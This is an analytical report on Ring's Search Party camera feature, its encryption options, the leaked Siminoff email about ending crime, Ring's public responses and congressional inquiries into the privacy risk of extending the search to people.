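End-to-end encryption, which owners can choose instead, removes the cloud member from the group. Ring then never has a key, so features that need its cloud to examine video stop working. Search Party should be one of them, but Ring does not list it among the features an owner loses, either in *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*, about a version it has since switched off, or in its British help page, *Using video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*. Both pages list Familiar Faces, Video Search and Person Detection. The omission is more likely an oversight than a sign that Search Party can examine video Ring has no key for.

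| Encryption | Video from the last 24 hours | Older video |
|---|---|---|
| Ring's earlier default | Ring can analyze it | Ring can analyze it |
| TAKE | Ring can analyze it for active features | Ring needs a key from the owner's app |
| End-to-end encryption | Ring cannot analyze it | Ring cannot analyze it |

The same rules would apply to a person search. TAKE would not prevent a search of the past day's video, or of new video as it came in. PPC Land's *Ring drops its copy of video keys as TAKE becomes default* (2026) points out more generally that Ring can still analyze the footage, even though it is giving up its ability to keep the keys afterward.

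Ring restricts the keys to features that are active on the customer's account, but this is a weaker safeguard when Ring decides which features start out active. Search Party is on by default, and if Ring launched a person search the same way, it would be active for every eligible customer who hadn't turned it off. The white paper doesn't say whether an owner's phone would have to approve a new cloud feature before that feature could use the keys.

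TAKE protects against searches of older video. If someone wanted Ring to trace a protester's movements over the previous month, Ring would have its own keys to only the last day of video. Not all customers have this protection yet, and Amazon has given no date for finishing the rollout.

Stored face data could weaken even this protection. Familiar Faces has to keep data on Emma's face long after Ring deletes the keys to the video that first showed her, and Amazon keeps the data on a named face until the owner deletes it. The white paper explains how Ring encrypts video but not how it protects this face data. A search that compared a new photo with stored face prints might not need the old video.

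End-to-end encryption is therefore the only one of these settings that would technically stop Ring from searching a camera's video for a person. Few owners are likely to use it. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*, written before TAKE, found that Ring leaves it off by default and doesn't mention it during setup, and that turning it on disables many of the features people buy the camera for. Some older cameras can't use it.

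### How short the step is

Critics think extending Search Party from dogs to people would be a small step, and 404 Media wrote that picturing it required no imagination "of any sort". Ring responds that it built the detector specifically for dogs.

Ring is probably right about the detector. Training software to tell Labradors apart does not enable it to tell people apart, and Ring could not turn it into a person search by changing a setting. Some critics seem to imagine that it could be nearly that simple. Biometric Update describes them as suggesting that a tool for finding a dog "could easily be adapted to locate people".

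EFF has a better argument, which Ring's answer doesn't address. Like Engadget, EFF imagines Ring combining the face recognition from Familiar Faces with the neighborhood search from Search Party. Ring would replace the dog detector with the software it already uses to recognize people, and keep the posts, the alerts and the access to other owners' cameras.

To combine them, Ring would still have to search face data across accounts that it now keeps apart, or compare a new photo with the faces in each camera's recent video. It would also have to pay for the computing. Neither looks especially difficult for a company owned by Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud providers.

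Distant faces, changed clothes and false matches are the harder technical problems. They limit how well a person search would work, but they would not stop Ring from releasing a bad one. Ring promoted Search Party with a Super Bowl advertisement when it had found about a hundred dogs. A person search that found someone only occasionally could still attract many users, and most of the harm would come from its mistakes.

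Within the law, Ring would decide the rest, including whether owners must opt in, who may start a search, whether police may do so, and whether a match goes first to the camera's owner. Customers would have little part in these decisions unless Ring asked them. The analysis runs in the cloud, so Ring could add a new kind of search without anyone installing anything, and the Mozilla Foundation notes that the cameras update their own software anyway.

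A search for missing people, which Siminoff has said he toyed with, would be the easiest version to build. The family would supply good photos and a description of the clothes. The search would usually cover the past few hours, for which Ring still has the keys, and camera owners could decide whether to share a clip, as they do now. Many people would welcome it. But once it existed, Ring would also have the technical parts of a search for suspects, and the main thing keeping the police from using it would be Ring's rule about who may upload the photo.

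## How Ring answered reporters and what Congress asked

In response to the leak, a Ring spokesperson gave much the same statement to 404 Media, TechRadar and The Independent. The spokesperson didn't dispute the published sentences or disavow the hope of ending neighborhood crime. Most of the statement described what Ring's features do today, but the email had alarmed people because of what it suggested about future features.

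### The statement, claim by claim

Only one sentence of the spokesperson's reply interpreted the email or dealt with the future. The spokesperson said Siminoff was speaking broadly about "the long-term potential of customer-controlled features and technologies working together". The published lines of the email partly support this, since Siminoff named no product in them besides Search Party. But "customer-controlled" is the spokesperson's addition, and Siminoff wrote nothing in those lines about who would control what.

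The words "working together" deserve more attention because EFF and Engadget worry that Ring will combine its features, above all Familiar Faces and Search Party. The spokesperson confirmed that Siminoff had some combination in mind but didn't say which. It could be as harmless as one house's camera switching on the lights next door.

The sentence Ring supplied doesn't mention tracking, so it is a weaker denial than some readers were told. Android Authority itself added that Siminoff was not "outlining any specific expansion into tracking people".

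The spokesperson also said that "no single feature is designed to 'zero out crime'". This is almost certainly true of Ring's present features, and it is consistent with Siminoff's email, since he saw Search Party's foundation as one important piece of a much larger job. But it doesn't address the critics' fear that Ring would extend Search Party to people, because a feature can search for people without being designed to end crime by itself.

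According to the same sentence, tools like Search Party are "purpose-built for specific use cases". This does little to restrict Ring, because it can keep adding tools for new purposes. Fire Watch, for example, looks for smoke and flames, so Ring presumably needed different detection software, yet the tool runs under the Search Party name and on the same outdoor cameras.

Ring's most reassuring claim was that Search Party for Dogs "does not process human biometrics or track people". This too is about the present, and no published evidence contradicts it, but it covers only the dog search. Amazon told Senator Markey in a November 2025 letter that another Ring feature, Familiar Faces, "uses biometric data". Outsiders also have to take the claim about Search Party largely on trust. When Markey asked whether any third party had audited Ring's biometric practices, Amazon answered only that its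 own privacy and security teams carry out assessments.

Even a search that compares only dogs will sometimes show people. If somebody has picked up the missing dog or put it on a lead, the matching clip also shows that person, and the camera's owner may send it to a stranger. Search Party isn't looking for the person, so the spokesperson's claim stands, but it is narrower than it may seem to someone worried about appearing in other people's videos.

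The Independent printed a line from Ring's spokesperson that TechRadar left out: "Across these features, sharing has always been the camera owner's choice." This matches how Search Party and Community Requests work, since nobody receives a clip until the owner sends it. But the statement covers only these features. Police can also get video with a warrant or, in an emergency, directly from Ring. Many critics had objected to the scan that comes before any sharing, and the spokesperson did not defend it. Ring described its own part as providing "relevant context about when sharing may be helpful", but its software decides which owners to ask and when, before those owners choose whether to share.

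Finally, the spokesperson said that Siminoff writes such emails knowing they may get out, and that "this isn't the first (or last) time". His 2016 "Going to war" message did leak, but that doesn't show what he expects when he writes. If the spokesperson's claim is true, Ring can't reasonably say that outsiders misread private enthusiasm, because Siminoff chose the words "zero out crime" knowing that outsiders might read them.

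Ring did not promise in this statement never to build a person search, and it doesn't seem to have promised that elsewhere. Its 2019 denial and its November 2025 denials to EFF and Patel were also about what Ring was building or could do at the time.

Denials like these can be true when Ring makes them and stop being true later. In 2025, six years after the 2019 denial, Ring released a face recognition feature called Familiar Faces. It is much milder than the watch lists in the 2019 documents, so Ring didn't break its word, but nobody could have predicted the feature from the 2019 answer.

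Companies rarely promise never to build something, so the lack of such a promise from Ring is weak evidence of a plan. Still, one sentence ruling out searches for people would have answered the main fear about the email, and Ring would have given up little by writing it if it had no interest in such searches. Two days before the leak, Siminoff had given a reason to think the company might be interested.

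### Siminoff's interviews, before and after the leak

Siminoff was already defending the Super Bowl advertisement in the press before the email leaked. In Good Morning America's *Ring privacy concerns after Super Bowl ad backlash* (2026), dated 13 February, he said that he "didn't expect" the backlash and insisted that Ring's strategy was "privacy first". He met Pogue on a Monday, apparently 16 February, so that interview also came before the leak and addressed complaints about the advertisement, not his email.

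Siminoff told Pogue, "It's your camera. It's your data. You're controlling it." He added that "Ring's not doing this collectively across everything". That is accurate about sharing but misleading about the search, which is collective. He may have been thinking only of the clips that people send.

He also told Pogue that Ring had emailed tens of millions of customers about Search Party several times, and said, "We didn't hide this thing." That answers the charge of secrecy well, but it does little to address The Verge's complaint that Ring should have asked.

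Holman (2026) wrote about Siminoff in The New York Times on 19 February, the day after the leak. It is unclear whether he spoke to her before or after the email became public. She called his appearances that week an "apology tour", or maybe an "explanation tour". Davia Temin, a corporate crisis strategist, told her that Siminoff was stressing the most important point, that Ring wanted customers to have control.

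That may well be good public relations advice, but it doesn't help much with the email, because an owner's control over sharing a clip doesn't affect what Ring decides its cameras should look for. Newser's *Leaked Ring Email* (2026) connected the two stories that same morning and concluded that the "memo isn't helping".

Siminoff's interview with Fortune, which Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez published on 3 March, came after the leak. It is mostly about the kidnapping of Nancy Guthrie. Siminoff said that a video of a suspicious car two and a half miles from her home had recently come in through Ring's network. The article doesn't establish whether the car was connected to the kidnapping.

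The Fortune article does not mention the October email. It also shows no sign that the leak made Siminoff more careful, since he argued that the case proved the value of "video and more video".

### A search for missing people

Siminoff had toyed with a search for missing people that would cover children and Silver Alerts, which are public notices about missing older people, often with dementia. He told Pogue that the idea made sense "especially in places like Minnesota", where someone who wanders off in winter can be in danger. Pogue noted that about 2,500 Silver Alerts are issued a year.

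That is about seven a day nationwide, so searches tied to these alerts would be rare, which could be a useful safeguard. Police or state authorities normally issue the alerts, so an official would already have checked that the person was missing. A man looking for his ex-girlfriend could not start a search by posting her photo.

But then officials would be starting searches for people across private cameras, which many critics of Search Party fear. Ring could instead let families start the searches, as dog owners do now. That would keep the police out, but the ex-boyfriend could start a search too unless Ring found a way to check who was asking and why.

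Siminoff did not name any of the "unintended consequences" that he said Ring would have to think about first. The hardest would probably involve missing children. A teenager may have run away from violence at home, or a parent in a custody dispute may report as missing a child who is safe with the other parent. A neighbor who sent in a clip would then be telling the wrong person where to look. Letting camera owners choose whether to share doesn't solve this, because they can't know the family's history.

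He said that Ring was "not at all actively working on it". He was talking off the cuff, so the word "actively" should not be given too much weight, but he did not reject the idea. He described unintended consequences as the first thing to work through, not as a reason to drop it. A flat promise never to search for people would have ruled out a feature he saw sense in. That may be why Ring's spokesperson didn't make one two days later, although the spokesperson never gave that reason.

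In assessing Ring's statement, Android Authority thought the company "almost certainly" had no plans for mass surveillance any time soon, but would be unlikely to announce such plans if it had them. Siminoff did tell a journalist about a search for missing people that Ring wasn't building, and he would probably announce that feature proudly if Ring ever made it. But a search for suspects would be much harder to advertise, so his openness about finding missing people doesn't tell us how open he would be about finding suspects.

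### Krishnamoorthi's letter

On 26 February, eight days after the leak, Krishnamoorthi sent Siminoff a four-page letter with seven requests and a deadline of 12 March. Krishnamoorthi seems to be the only member of Congress who cited the email in writing. Markey had written to Amazon about Familiar Faces on 30 October 2025, more than three months before the leak, and he was responding to the advertisement when he commented on mass surveillance.

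Krishnamoorthi's letter mentions the email in only one sentence. He was more concerned that Ring scans recordings, including those made near hospitals, schools, clinics and courthouses, with what he called "only passive consent" from camera owners. He also wrote at length about Flock, which he was already investigating, and about the Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion.

His staff seem to have written the letter in a hurry. It is addressed to Siminoff but describes what "your founder, Jamie Siminoff" reportedly said to employees. It ends by noting that another House committee has jurisdiction over federal elections, which have nothing to do with Ring. More seriously, it claims Ring can scan footage "on its own initiative". That is wrong about the feature as it works today, because a search for a dog starts when somebody reports one missing, though Ring did turn the setting on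 at its own initiative.

Ring could have answered several of the requests by citing material that it or Flock had already published. The table shows what was public by the deadline.

| Request | What was already public |
|---|---|
| 1. How Ring's devices collect, classify and track recordings, and how Search Party uses the data | Ring's help pages outline the dog search |
| 2. What personal information Ring stores, and whether it trains AI models on it | Amazon told Markey that Ring trains on customers' biometric data only with their express consent, for example in beta trials |
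| 3. Ring's policies on storing footage, and when police and others can get it | Ring's legal guidelines require a search warrant for video, except in emergencies |
| 4. Documents and communications about using Search Party or other features to identify individuals | Ring had released no such documents; the public had leaked excerpts |
| 5. What footage Ring shares with Flock | None, because the companies cancelled the link before launching it |
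| 6. How Ring responds to ICE, the border agency, postal inspectors and other agencies | Siminoff told Pogue that Ring had never given ICE data |
| 7. Contracts and agreements with federal or other law enforcement agencies | Siminoff told Pogue that Ring had no relationship with ICE or other federal agencies |

Ring answered questions about ICE and other federal agencies in an interview, in only a few words. A written reply to a congressman would have been more useful, especially if it distinguished voluntary arrangements from legal demands, since a company can have no relationship with an agency and still receive a warrant from it.

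The fourth request could have settled what the October email meant. Krishnamoorthi asked for records on the "use or potential" of Search Party or other doorbell features to identify individuals, including to "prevent or respond to criminal activity". Because he included potential uses, Ring could not have answered fully by saying that it had no such product. The request would cover the complete October email, if Siminoff had such uses in mind when he wrote it, and any notes on the missing-person idea. It has no start date, so it would also cover the 2019 proposals for watch lists and suspect matching.

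The request's breadth is also a weakness. Because Familiar Faces identifies individuals, the request covers nearly every internal message about developing it, and no company would hand over all of those messages within two weeks. A narrower request for the full email and any proposal to search for a person across several owners' cameras would have been harder to refuse.

### What a ranking member can compel

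Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, was the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee for health care and financial services. He could ask Ring for information but could not force the company to provide it.

The letter says that the Oversight Committee may investigate "any matter" at "any time", but Republicans controlled the committee, and a subpoena would have needed a majority vote or the chairman's signature. Krishnamoorthi sent copies to James Comer, who chaired the full committee, and to Glenn Grothman, who chaired the subcommittee. Ring could ignore the deadline without legal penalty unless one of them took up the matter or enough Republicans voted with the Democrats.

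He was in a stronger position when he wrote to Amazon about Ring's privacy practices on 19 February 2020, because he chaired a subcommittee then. In the 2026 letter he complained that Ring had failed to put stronger protections in place in the "more than five years" since. This is too harsh if he meant that Ring had done nothing, because it replaced private police emails with public posts in 2021. The complaint is easier to defend if he meant that the cameras record people who never agreed to it.

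Neither Ring nor Krishnamoorthi appears to have published a reply, and neither has disclosed a subpoena. Ring may have answered privately or briefed Krishnamoorthi's staff, as companies often do.

A company may well answer a lawmaker who can't compel it to, as Amazon did with Markey. He was also in the minority, and Amazon replied in 22 days, going through his questions one by one. It gave some precise answers, telling him that 2,723 police departments and 626 fire departments used the service through which public agencies post on Neighbors, along with 43 animal services and a handful of community art centers and theater groups.

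Other answers were much less detailed. When Markey asked how people would learn that a camera might be collecting their biometric data, Amazon referred him to its previous answer, about reminding camera owners to follow the law. When he asked whether Ring shares face recognition data with law enforcement, Amazon sent him a link to its guidelines. Markey got facts about existing products, and he had not asked for internal documents. Krishnamoorthi's fourth request was for internal documents, so we can't infer much from Amazon's reply to Markey about how it would have handled that request.

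### What Ring has done since

Siminoff told Pogue in February that he had no intention of shutting down Search Party. Ring has since brought it to Britain, along with Neighbors (spelled "Neighbours" there). Eastern Eye's *Amazon Ring Is Coming for Your Neighbourhood WhatsApp Group* (2026) gave the launch date as 21 October and described the service as a challenge to noisy local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. People can join without owning a Ring camera, as in the United States.

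Some British coverage was hostile even before the service opened. Biometric Update's *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (2026) came out on 19 October, two days earlier. "Biometric" describes Familiar Faces, which had reached Britain that April, better than it describes a message board or a search for dogs. But a British customer can now have Familiar Faces and the dog search on the same doorbell, so people understandably discuss them together.

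Wilmot wrote that "participating" camera owners would help look for missing pets. That wording doesn't show whether Search Party is on by default in Britain. It may suggest that British owners have to sign up, but Ring also uses it on its American help page, and cameras in the US take part unless the owner turns the feature off.

Ring has given customers more control over their video than its critics might have predicted in February. In August, it announced TAKE, its new default encryption, which Bonk (2026), in *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns*, presented as a response to privacy concerns. TAKE fits the spokesperson's emphasis on "customer-controlled" features, although Ring can still analyze recent video under it.

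Ring appears to have announced no new uses for Search Party between the leak and early December 2026, since it had announced Fire Watch before the leak. It has expanded Search Party to another country but, as far as anyone has reported, not to searching for people. That is consistent with everything the spokesperson said about the present. It is only modest evidence about Ring's intentions, because the reaction to the advertisement gave the company good reason to wait even if it badly wanted to add a search for people.

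Ring has been slow to deliver even the harmless extension to cats that it promised at the start. Familiar Faces, announced at the same time, arrived in December 2025, on the schedule reported in RTTNews' *Ring unveils new 4K cameras with AI feature*. But a year after the announcement, the version of Search Party that Ring was preparing for Britain was still only for dogs.
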